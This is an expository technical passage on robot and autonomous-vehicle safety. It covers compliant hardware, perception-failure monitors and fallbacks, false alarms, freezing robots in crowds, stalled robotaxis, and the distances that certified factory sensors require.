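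Measuring force directly can help. In *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (2025), a learned policy that received force readings applied 62% less force to a familiar tissue sample than one without them, and succeeded three times as often. The policy had no safety filter, so nothing guaranteed a maximum force.

### Soft hardware and low speed

Soft padding reduces the impact force even if every sensor fails. Padding with a stiffness of 10 kN/m and a hand with a stiffness of 75 kN/m act together like a single spring of 8.8 kN/m, which reduces the force of an impact at 0.25 m/s from 97 N to 33 N. If the hand is twice as stiff as expected, the force rises by only 3%, compared with 41% without padding. The padding has to be thick enough, because once it is fully compressed, the contact becomes stiff again.

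Springs inside the joints or wrist can protect people and objects in a similar way, but they make positioning less precise. With a stiffness of 10 kN/m, a 10 N load moves the gripper by 1 mm. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Guarding Force*, add that compliant parts increase weight and maintenance, and that an ordinary spring has a fixed stiffness that may not suit every task.

Halving the speed halves the force of an impact, whatever the stiffness. The designer still has to assume a stiffness and a mass to choose a safe speed, but errors in them matter less because they enter the calculation as a square root. However, a slower robot takes longer to complete each movement. According to Zanella and colleagues, most industrial sites cannot detect which body part the robot might hit, so they assume the worst case. If that is a pinned face, the 2 kg robot may move at only 0.17 m/s and takes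 3 s to travel 50 cm, compared with a third of a second at the 1.5 m/s allowed for a free hand.

Neither method prevents crushing if the motors keep pushing. An arm pushing into a pinned hand at a steady 5 cm/s would exert 140 N after 37 ms. The padding would extend this to about 320 ms, giving a force sensor much more time to trigger a stop. Limiting the motors' torque could also cap the force but would reduce the weight the arm could lift.

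## Detecting perception failure and falling back

Soft padding still works when the sensors fail, but it cannot keep a robot from rolling off a loading dock. To prevent that, the robot has to detect that its perception has failed and switch to a fallback. A runtime monitor is software that looks for such failures while the robot is working. It has no access to the true state either, so it has to rely on indirect signs.

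### What a monitor can observe

A missing measurement is the easiest failure to detect. The monitor in *RoboMATCH* (2026) twice halted a robot early while it was putting bottles into a dustbin, because the distance from bottle to bin had become unavailable. A wrong measurement is harder to detect because it arrives on time and looks like a correct one.

Disagreement between sensors is one sign of a wrong measurement. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes monitors built for Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's lidar, camera and radar detectors each produce a list of obstacles, and another module merges these into a fourth list. The monitors compare the four lists in pairs. A comparison fails if the two lists contain different numbers of obstacles in the area both cover, place the same obstacle at least 2.5 m apart, or label it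 differently. In simulation, the monitors gave enough warning to stop the car before an accident, and they usually ran in under 5 milliseconds.

A failed comparison shows that at least one of the two lists is wrong, but not which one. A system that compares outputs in pairs needs at least 2k + 1 outputs to identify k faulty ones, so it needs three to identify one. Boeing's redesigned MCAS has only two outputs to compare, so it cannot identify a faulty one this way.

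A monitor can also check whether the measurements are physically possible. An obstacle should not vanish while in plain view, and a car's estimated position should not jump. Such a check could have caught Schiaparelli's negative height estimate. It would miss the odometry that undercounts distance by 18%, because a robot moving at 1 m/s would seem to be moving at 0.82 m/s, which is physically possible.

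Other monitors check for inputs unlike the training data. One method trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, which tends to produce a poor reconstruction when the image is unlike those in training. The method misses errors on images that look ordinary, such as a clean glass door in a familiar corridor. A wide spread in the outputs of several networks is another sign of trouble, but networks trained on the same data can all give the same wrong answer, as they did in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone.

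Comparing channels cannot detect an error that they all share. Antonante and colleagues describe two classifiers, trained on similar data, that choose the same wrong label. Shared errors also make redundancy less valuable than it seems. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If half of each detector's misses have a common cause, such as thick fog, both miss the person about once in 200 encounters, and comparing their outputs shows no disagreement.

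### A margin that grows with unfamiliarity

A monitor's output can also be a matter of degree. ATOM-CBF, which Yun and Azizan released in November 2025, scores how unfamiliar each measurement is and widens the safety margin accordingly. It builds on the MR-CBF, the filter whose margin covers errors up to a fixed bound ε, and replaces the fixed bound with one that changes at every step:

1. Train a network to estimate the state from sensor data, and add a module that gives each input an uncertainty score.
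2. Collect more data from the same conditions as the training data, with the true state for each input.
3. Discard any input whose score is more than one standard deviation from the average.
4. Divide the estimation error by the score for each remaining input, and keep the largest ratio for each state variable.
5. While the robot is moving, multiply those ratios by the latest score and combine the results into ε.

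If the largest ratio for distance is 5 cm per unit of score, the distance part of the margin is 5 cm at a score of 1 and 30 cm at a score of 6. The filter doesn't need true states after calibration, but it assumes that errors on unfamiliar inputs grow no faster than the score, which isn't guaranteed.

Yun and Azizan tried two kinds of score. Deep Ensembles measures the spread among the predictions of several networks. SCOD takes less computation because it uses a single network, and it compares that network's sensitivity at the new input with a stored summary of its sensitivity on the training data.

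They first simulated a small racing car with a laser scanner. Its perception network had learned from circular obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m, and the ordinary barrier filter reached the goal every time with those. They then used squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 m, and ran 1,000 trials per filter:

| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided | Distance errors within the bound |
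|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBF | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% | Not applicable |
| ATOM-CBF with SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% | 20.6% |
| ATOM-CBF with Deep Ensembles | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% | 70.3% |

Both versions of ATOM-CBF prevented every collision, but the ensemble's scores rose so sharply on the new shapes that the car usually got stuck. With SCOD, the distance error exceeded its calculated bound about four times in five. The MR-CBF theorem assumes the error stays within the bound, so it does not explain why the SCOD version avoided collisions. Yun and Azizan also gave the filter each obstacle's radius, so the network did not have to estimate the size of the unfamiliar shapes.

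In the other simulation, a Unitree Go2 robot used a camera and a neural network trained on high-contrast scenes containing a sphere. When tested with a cube in dense fog, the robot collided in 97% of 100 trials using the ordinary filter, compared with 2% in familiar scenes. It had no collisions under either version of ATOM-CBF. But the robot had no goal to reach in this test, so the results don't show whether it could still have done anything useful.

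The method's main weakness is in step 3, where Yun and Azizan discard outliers because some inputs have a very low uncertainty score but a substantial error, which would make the ratio enormous. When they kept almost all the data, the SCOD version reached its goal in only 28.3% of trials. Discarding these inputs makes the filter practical, but it also removes the evidence of confident mistakes, which a margin based on uncertainty cannot cover.

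### A simple detector that can override a learned one

If engineers cannot verify the learned detector, they can add a simpler one that they can verify. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adapts the established Simplex control design, in which a simple, reliable controller takes over when a more capable one brings the system close to danger. Here, learned software drives the car while a separate safety layer checks lidar data for obstacles. If the learned software misses an obstacle that the car might hit, the safety layer brakes the car to a full stop.

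The safety layer uses Depth Clustering, a geometric algorithm that separates lidar points on the ground from points on obstacles and groups the latter. Bansal and colleagues derive a condition under which it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x:

y ≥ kx + b.

The constants k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. If k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 m, the algorithm detects every obstacle at least 50 cm tall within 20 m. A car that takes 0.2 s to react and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop within 20 m from speeds up to 15.4 m/s (55 km/h). If the car also has to avoid obstacles only 30 cm tall, the guaranteed detection range falls to 10 m and the maximum safe speed to 10.5 m/s (38 km/h).

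The safety layer does not classify obstacles, because a car can avoid a collision by staying out of occupied space, whatever occupies it. Uber's software lost Elaine Herzberg's path each time it reclassified her, and a detector without classes cannot fail in that way. But the layer's safety guarantee assumes stationary obstacles, so it would not have covered Herzberg, who was crossing the road.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) tested the design in the CARLA driving simulator. To imitate a missed detection, the researchers recorded the learned driver's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned driver crashed in all ten runs, while Perception Simplex stopped in time in all ten. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger, Perception Simplex braked so readily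 that it completed only one run in ten.

The remedy is to let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries. The layer then brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. This raised completion to seven runs in ten, still without a collision. In a separate simulation, the safety layer reported missed obstacles to the planner instead of braking at once, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early.

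The drawback is that the safety layer now depends on a learned output. Bansal and colleagues argue that a car needs correct lane estimates to drive safely anyway, and prove that the guarantee still holds when only obstacle detection fails. They describe the added risk when both fail as marginal, but their formula allows it to be large. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. When both errors occur, the risk of a crash is 10% with the original design and 51% with the new one. Both errors could well occur together, because one end-to-end network produces the lane and obstacle estimates from the same sensor data.

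### Keeping a way out

An alarm is useful only if the robot still has a safe action to take. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, therefore plan the fallback before perception fails. They divide the robot's information into perception that may fail and simpler measurements, such as speed, that they assume stay accurate. The designer chooses a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using only the simpler measurements.

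Like a predictive safety filter, the planner takes an action only if a fallback will still be available afterward. This planner's fallback must reach the recovery set without relying on perception and be safe for every state the robot could actually be in, given the assumed error bound.

Sinha and colleagues simulated a drone that had to cross a busy road, with landing spots on either side as its recovery set. The drone slowed before the road and crossed only once it had a plan that would always let it land on one side or the other. A version that looked for a landing spot only after its vision failed came down on the road. These tests assumed a monitor that detected perception failures perfectly.

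One study tested a realistic monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. The aircraft's vision network had been trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, and its estimates became badly wrong in rain. The monitor used an autoencoder's reconstruction error to detect failures, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers recorded 100 runs and took the reconstruction error at the first moment in each run when the error in the vision network's estimate exceeded its bound. Conformal prediction then limits the chance of missing that moment in a new run, though a 1% limit needs at least 100 recorded failures.

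In 900 test runs, false alarms were close to zero even with a 5% limit on misses. With a 10% limit, the aircraft never left the runway, and in over 80% of the runs in which it stopped, it would have left the runway had it not stopped. The test conditions came from the same distribution as the calibration runs, and the guarantee weakens if the two distributions differ.

The fallback also depends on its own sensors. The survey *Physical AI* warns that a shared sensing or timing failure can invalidate both the check on an action and the fallback. If the aircraft's speed sensor failed along with its vision, the braking plan could be wrong too.

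### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that checks 10 frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. If it raises a false alarm on 0.1% of frames and each alarm stops the robot, the robot stops unnecessarily 36 times an hour. If perception fails once in ten hours and the monitor detects it, 360 of the robot's 361 stops in that time are false alarms. For even half the stops to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 360,000 frames.

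Requiring three alarms in a row would nearly eliminate false stops if false alarms were independent. Three in a row would then occur about once in 28,000 hours, and the robot would lose only 0.2 s of warning. But a shiny patch of floor can trigger the monitor for as long as it stays in view. If false alarms come in bursts of ten frames, the robot stops 3.6 times an hour, and the three-frame rule prevents none of those stops. In ten hours, 36 of 37 stops would still be false.

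Detecting failures was easier for the aircraft's monitor because its test regularly included bad weather. If perception failed in only one run in 10,000, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per run would raise about 100 false alarms for each real failure.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a learned monitor that checks whether a robot's task is going to plan. On a real robot packing reels, it detected 15 of 18 failures and raised no false alarms in 40 trials. With so few trials, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

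A milder response makes false alarms less disruptive. A robot that slows from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s for two seconds loses one second, whereas one that stops and waits for a person to restart it may lose minutes. Sinha and colleagues' planner cannot resume normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends the run.

### Is stopping safe?

False alarms would be only a nuisance if stopping were always safe. The argument that it is has three premises:

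1. The robot can stop before it reaches a hazard.
2. The place where it stops is safe to occupy.
3. Stopping harms nobody.

An arm in a fenced factory cell usually meets all three. But an arm can violate the third if it freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table, because the hand stays trapped.

A drone would fall if it switched off its motors in flight. It can hover instead, but staying in one place requires a position estimate, which may be what has failed. If the wind carries it at 0.3 m/s, it drifts 18 m in a minute. Landing ends the drift, but the drone may be above a road. In *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023), a simulated air taxi halts its descent when a simple detector finds an obstacle in its path. This avoids the collision, but the air taxi then has to find somewhere else to land before its power runs out.

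A legged robot in mid-stride may need to take another step onto a safe foothold to regain its balance. Cutting the power makes it fall. If a 50 kg humanoid's centre of mass drops by 70 cm, the fall releases about 340 joules, more than a thousand times the 0.30 J limit that Mulkana and colleagues set for their gripper. A better fallback is to step to a stable stance and crouch, but this won't work on a staircase.

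All three premises can fail for a driverless car in traffic. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis froze in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, some on overpasses and elevated roads, trapping passengers for up to two hours. According to Caixin Global (2026), a suspected system failure triggered the cars' safety stops. There were minor collisions, and some passengers got out among moving traffic, but police reported no injuries. In the Cruise accident, pulling over caused the harm, so a car needs to know its surroundings to choose between stopping and moving.

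### Robotaxis in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but made so many requests at once that a backlog developed. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that robotaxis could lose contact with the people who assist them.

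Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and forced other drivers to swerve around them. After a public hearing in March 2026, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

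The cars may have perceived everything correctly, and waiting for confirmation at a dark junction is a reasonable precaution for a single car. The third premise failed because one event made hundreds of cars need the same help at once. If 20 operators each take 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any cars wait. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so after an hour 1,200 cars are waiting and the last will wait half an hour. These numbers are illustrative because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has for each car.

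Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has since begun giving the cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but cars will cross some junctions without a check that Waymo once considered worthwhile.

Stalled cars have blocked the city's streets since then for other reasons. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some ran out of charge and held up traffic. A car with a flat battery cannot move aside even when its software detects that it should. In November 2026, several more got stuck on flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Stopping short of deep water is sensible, but a car that plans its fallback in advance would turn onto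 another street or park before the flooded stretch, while it still had room.

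## When caution stops the robot

A robot can also stop when all its sensors work, because the margins around the people it detects leave it no room to move. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd is complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless detours.

### Four premises and a corridor

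The robot freezes when four premises hold together:

1. The further ahead the robot predicts, the less certain each person's position becomes.
2. The robot must keep out of every place where a person might be.
3. Nobody will make room for the robot.
4. The crowd is dense enough for those places to block every route.

Suppose a person with a radius of 0.25 m is walking down the middle of a 3 m corridor towards a robot with a radius of 0.35 m. The gap between the person and each wall is 1.25 m. The robot takes up 0.7 m of that, leaving 0.55 m for error. If the filter has to allow for an error of more than 0.55 m in the person's predicted sideways position, it finds no path on either side.

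The filter can find a path only if the uncertainty in the person's sideways position stays within 0.55 m. If the person can drift sideways at up to 0.3 m/s, the uncertainty reaches that limit when the filter predicts 1.8 s ahead. If the tracker can also be off by 10 cm, only 0.45 m is left for drift, and the filter finds no path for any meeting more than 1.5 s away.

### Why better predictions are not enough

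Predicting each person more precisely can prevent freezing in simple cases, such as one person in a corridor, where a perfect prediction would let the robot through. Trautman and Krause argue that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty has much to do with freezing, which is too strong for this case. Trautman's later thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013), accepts that reducing uncertainty helps in sparse crowds but argues that it fails in dense ones.

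Four people walking side by side down the middle of the corridor take up 2 m and leave 0.5 m on each side, so a robot 0.7 m wide cannot pass even if it knows exactly where each of them will walk. Trautman argues more generally that even a robot with perfect predictions can use only the space that other people's paths leave free. The floor area is fixed, so enough people will fill it. Uncertainty about where they will walk can only block more space.

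People get through such crowds because they adjust to one another. If the four walkers move 20 cm to one side, the gap on the other side is just wide enough for the robot. Trautman and Krause therefore reject premise 3 and have the robot model mutual accommodation, in which everyone, including the robot, makes some room. The method has four steps:

1. Predict a range of likely paths for the robot and for each person separately.
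2. Combine these into possible futures, each with one path per person and one for the robot.
3. Reduce the probability of any future in which two of them come close together.
4. Find the most probable future, move the robot one step along its path in that future, and repeat with new measurements.

In step 3, the software multiplies the probability by 1 − αe^(−d²/2h²) for each pair at each moment. Here d is the distance between the two, h sets the scale of the safety margin and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two paths meet, 0.40 at a distance of h and 0.99 at 3h. A future in which the walkers part slightly can then be more probable than one in which they walk straight into the robot.

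Trautman warns against the simpler assumption that people will give way to whatever path the robot picks, which would make the robot aggressive and potentially dangerous. In the joint model, if a person keeps walking straight at the robot, the prediction gradually changes and the robot goes around them. But the prediction has to change while the robot still has time to stop or turn.

### Tests in a lunchtime crowd

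In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the idea in a university cafeteria. Over about three months, they recorded 488 runs in which a robot had to cross 6 m of floor among people getting lunch. An operator stopped the robot if it came within 1 m of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The team counted those runs as unsafe.

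A planner that predicted people well but ignored cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs. To avoid the crowd, the robot often crept along the walls, but it could not steer precisely enough to do that safely. The basic cooperative planner was unsafe in 28% of 89 runs, and a version that also predicted which food counters people were heading for was unsafe in 19% of 108 runs.

These totals exaggerate the benefit because the cooperative planners ran more often in thin crowds. Judging by their failure rates at each density, they would have failed in about 42% of runs instead of 28%, and about 32% instead of 19%, if they had faced the same crowds as the non-cooperative planner. The best planner would then have been unsafe about half as often as the non-cooperative one, instead of a third as often. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all of these planners failed consistently.

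A fourth planner drove straight towards the goal and slowed or stopped whenever a collision seemed too likely. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward and waited for the crowd to thin out.

The operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how people behaved. People also had to see the robot before they could make room for it. The first version was so easy to miss in a crowd that the team gave it a torso-sized frame, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

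*HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that moves with the flow of a crowd. The robot crossed part of a busy science museum 20 times without freezing or colliding, but it moved only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor.

Modelling cooperation does not always prevent freezing. In *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) simulated crowds of up to 21 people in a 3 m by 3 m area. They compared their own learned policy with ORCA, a geometric method that assumes both parties will share the work of avoiding a collision. ORCA was safe but often froze, because in a tight crowd no velocity satisfied all its constraints. The learned policy reached the goal in more than 99% of runs, but only 86% of runs reached it without a collision. A collision in about one run in seven would be unacceptable in hospital corridors, which the paper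 gives as an example setting.

### Who makes room?

A robot can move faster if it relies on people to step aside, but this shifts effort and risk onto them. Collision counts do not measure that burden, because even a robot that does not avoid people will have few collisions if everyone dodges it.

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, measure who does the dodging. They first calculate how close two people, or a person and a robot, would come if both kept their current velocities. They then credit each with the part of the conflict that its own changes in speed or direction removed. In one simulation, a robot crossed a 10 m by 10 m area among 20 people. These are the median shares of each conflict that the robot and the people resolved:

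| Robot | Share resolved by the robot | Share resolved by people |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its surroundings | 0% | 99% |
| Reacts only within 1 m | 3% | 64% |
| Uses the same avoidance rule as the people | 33% | Not stated |

The simulated people always tried to avoid the robot, but a real person may be looking at a phone or unable to move quickly. Probst and colleagues also caution that the measure does not show what share of the avoiding would be fair. A robot overtaking someone, for instance, should do all of it.

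People do similar work on real streets. *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets* (Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti, 2024) studied videos of delivery robots. In examples from the study listed by the University of Nottingham, people moved aside or adjusted their pace to stay behind a robot, and a window cleaner paused his work to let one pass, then tapped it with his foot when it slowed. A street with many robots would require many of these small favours.

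A designer can reduce the risk to people by letting the robot rely on their cooperation to make progress but not to avoid a collision. The planner can choose a path that depends on the four walkers parting, while the filter allows each step only if the robot could still stop in time even if they kept walking straight. At 0.3 m/s, a robot that brakes at 2 m/s² needs less than 3 cm to stop. It can edge forward to show where it is heading, though someone who has not noticed it could still walk into it.

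### What other remedies give up

A filter that accepts a stated risk of collision can let the robot use the corridor again. Suppose the error in the single walker's predicted sideways position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.30 m. Limiting the collision risk to 1% requires a margin of 0.70 m, so the filter finds no path. Limiting it to 5% requires only 0.49 m, so the robot may go. If the robot keeps right against the wall and nobody reacts, it will hit the person in about 3% of encounters. With 100 encounters a day, it would hit about three people daily unless they step aside, so this remedy may also depend on their cooperation.

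Planning with future observations relies on measurements the robot has not yet taken. If the walker is 2 s away and can drift at 0.3 m/s, the filter has to allow for 0.6 m of drift and finds no path. But in one second the robot will have a new measurement and will need to allow for only 0.3 m. It can keep moving for that second, provided it could still stop at the end of it. Trautman describes planners that keep the predicted uncertainty as small as the measurement noise. These are less protected if something blocks the camera and the expected measurement never arrives. Measurements also can't help when four people walking abreast leave no room to pass. If the problem is poor information, a robot can instead move to a place where it can measure better.

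Another option is to soften the constraint. The filter then requires

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x)) ≥ −s,

where s, the slack, is zero or positive and carries a large penalty. The filter can now always return an action, but the barrier guarantee does not cover steps where s is above zero. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a filter of this kind, which the researchers tested in 100 simulated scenarios at each of three crowd sizes, with 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians. Its advantage in success rate over four planners grew as the crowds became denser. The slack reveals which actions met the original constraint, but by itself it does not make the other actions safe. A separate check can reject those actions before the robot carries them out, but if no alternative passes, the robot has to stop after all.

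*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) tries to prevent freezing by predicting where pedestrians would trap or obstruct the robot and steering it around that area. It reports over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in difficult scenes. However, the robot has to leave the direct route, which may be the only route in a narrow corridor.

Some caution comes from a crude model of the robot's shape and can be removed with little downside. *Reactive Robot-Centric Safety for Autonomous Navigation in Constrained and Dynamic Environments* (2026) describes a four-legged robot whose filter kept obstacles at least 0.8 m from its centre in every direction. The robot therefore needed a gap 1.6 m wide, and the filter pushed it back from a narrower one. Replacing this circle with an ellipse that extended 0.9 m forwards and backwards but only 0.45 m to each side reduced the required width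 to 0.9 m, and the robot passed through.

### Acting only on what is close

Distant measurements are often poor, so a designer may want the filter to ignore hazards until the robot is near them. Smaili and Berkane (2025), in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering*, do this by multiplying the barrier condition by a gate, γ:

γ(h(x))[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))] ≥ 0.

The gate is 0 when h is at least δ, so the filter leaves every action unchanged. It rises smoothly as h falls below δ and reaches 1 near the boundary of the safe set. Smaili and Berkane prove that the robot stays in the safe set, assuming that its actions can always change h and have no limits, and that the filter has the exact value of h whenever the gate is above 0.

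Multiplying the condition by a positive number does not change which actions satisfy it, so this gate only turns the filter on or off. Suppose a velocity-controlled robot is driving toward a wall at 1 m/s, where h is its distance from the wall, α(h) = h and δ = 0.5 m. The filter does nothing until the robot is 0.5 m away, then immediately cuts its speed to 0.5 m/s.

A second version phases the correction in by replacing the hard constraint with a penalty. With one of the formulas Smaili and Berkane suggest, the robot is moving at 0.63 m/s when it is 25 cm from the wall, where an ordinary filter would allow only 0.25 m/s. It stops at the wall if the distance estimate is exact. If the estimate is 10 cm too long, the robot hits the wall at 0.19 m/s, compared with 0.10 m/s under the ordinary filter. This version interferes less with the robot's motion but tolerates less error close to the hazard.

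The sensing range also limits the robot's speed. With a maximum braking rate of 2 m/s², h = d − v²/4 and δ = 0.5 m, the sensors must detect a wall from at least v²/4 + 0.5 m away. If they reach only 2 m, the robot must stay below about 2.4 m/s.

### When caution causes harm

A stopped robot can endanger people by blocking their way. Stalled robotaxis delayed emergency crews during San Francisco's power cut, but a car can block crews even when it correctly detects their siren. ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) quotes Mariano Elias of the city's fire department as saying that fire engines had ended up nose to nose with Waymo cars that recognised the siren and stopped. Stopping makes sense when a car is at the kerb, but a car that stops in the fire engine's path holds it up.

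Elias said the department had 31 internal reports on such vehicles. That number is not a rate, and some of the incidents may have had causes other than caution. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to ask for help, but this does not always work. In July 2026, NHTSA called on developers to address a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Its letter describes cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, but also cars driving into active emergency scenes, which is the opposite of excessive caution. Texas responded to similar incidents with rules that require licences and emergency response plans, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

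Indoors, a frozen robot could obstruct an evacuation. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) argues that robots in emergencies should take up as little of people's space as possible and avoid impeding their movement. A robot 70 cm wide that stops in the middle of the 3 m corridor leaves a 1.15 m lane on each side, while stopping against a wall leaves a single 2.3 m lane. In a 1 m doorway, it leaves only 30 cm, which is too narrow for anyone to get past. A robot therefore needs to choose where to stop before the crowd surrounds it.

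Abrupt stops endanger whoever is behind. Suppose a person is walking half a metre behind a robot, both are moving at 1 m/s, and the person takes 0.7 s to react. If the robot brakes at 2 m/s², the person has only 5 cm left to stop after reacting. If it brakes at 1 m/s², they have 30 cm. NHTSA has investigated the same danger on roads, where vehicles have hit cars from behind after false emergency braking.

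Jerky movement may also make people uncomfortable. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026), in *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, asked pedestrians to rate a robot under two automatic controllers and under remote control by a person. The pedestrians found remote control more comfortable, and their answers suggest that smoother movement was the reason. The more comfortable of the two automatic controllers was also the slower, so slowing down does not necessarily bother people.

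An overcautious filter also gives its operators a reason to weaken it or switch it off. Uber added a one-second delay before emergency braking in response to false alarms. Suppose a filter prevents 90% of collisions when it is on, but operators switch it off for half of the robot's working time because it is too disruptive. If the risk is the same throughout, the filter prevents only 45% of collisions. A less cautious filter that prevents 70% and stays on all the time would protect people better.

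## Certified factory sensors and learned perception

Factories use sensors to protect people from fast, heavy machines. These sensors detect whether something is in a protected area, but they can't distinguish a person from a pallet. A light curtain is a row of infrared beams between two posts, and it stops the machine when something interrupts a beam. A safety laser scanner sweeps a beam across a plane, usually near the floor, and stops the machine when it detects anything inside a zone that the installer has drawn.

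Certified factory sensors replace most of the estimates a safety filter needs with fixed assumptions, such as a standard walking speed. The remaining estimation is simple enough that engineers can calculate how often a fault will leave the machine running when it should stop.

### What a safety rating measures

Engineers call a fault dangerous if it disables the protection while the machine keeps moving, as when a scanner's output sticks at "clear". A fault that stops the machine for no reason counts as safe. Two standards grade safety functions by their rate of dangerous failure. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 3:

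| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | Safety integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | PL a | None |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | PL b | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | PL c | SIL 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | PL d | SIL 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | PL e | SIL 3 |

PL d allows at most one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in 114 years of continuous running. A thousand machines at that limit would have about nine dangerous failures a year in total. Engineers calculate the rate from component failure rates, the amount of redundancy and the share of faults that self-tests catch. The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes, so a chain that starts with an unrated camera has no level.

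The rate does not count people whom a working sensor fails to detect. Testers check for that separately by placing standard objects in the zone. *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers (DGUV), says the test piece for whole-body detection may be at most 200 mm across. The test is informative because a scanner's performance depends mainly on the object's size, distance and reflectivity. If a scanner detects a narrow, dark cylinder at the edge of its range, it will also detect a wider, brighter person there. A neural network has no equivalent test piece, because a network that detects a standing mannequin may still miss someone crouching behind a box.

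### The protective separation distance

Robots that share a space with people can use a method called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot stops if a person comes too close. ISO, the international standards body, calls the limit the protective separation distance and allows it to be fixed or to vary as the robot works. *ISO/TS 15066*, its specification for collaborative robots, calculates it as a sum, which *A Path for Realistic Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019) writes out:

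S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks towards a robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the robot then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 s. The values for C and Z_d below come from DGUV's examples, and the value for Z_r is an assumption.

| Term | What it allows for | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
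| S_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot's movement while braking | 1 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them | 0.85 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 m |

The three motion terms add up to 0.89 m, and the allowances bring the total to 1.80 m. Z_d and Z_r serve the same purpose as the error bound ε in a worst-case filter, and they make up only 6 cm of that total.

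The largest allowance is for reach. A coarse sensor may not detect an arm, so the designer must assume a hand is already 85 cm past the edge of the zone when the sensor first detects the body. According to DGUV, the current edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning such sensors, also adds the size of the smallest object the sensor can detect. With a 70 mm sensor, the total becomes 1.87 m. A 55 mm sensor can typically detect the upper arm, which reduces the reach allowance to 39 cm and the total to 1.39 m.

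Every extra 0.1 s of reaction time also adds 26 cm to the required separation, because both the person and the robot keep moving. If a learned detector takes 0.2 s longer to respond than a scanner because it has to process an image, it adds 52 cm, which is more than the reduction from using a sharper sensor.

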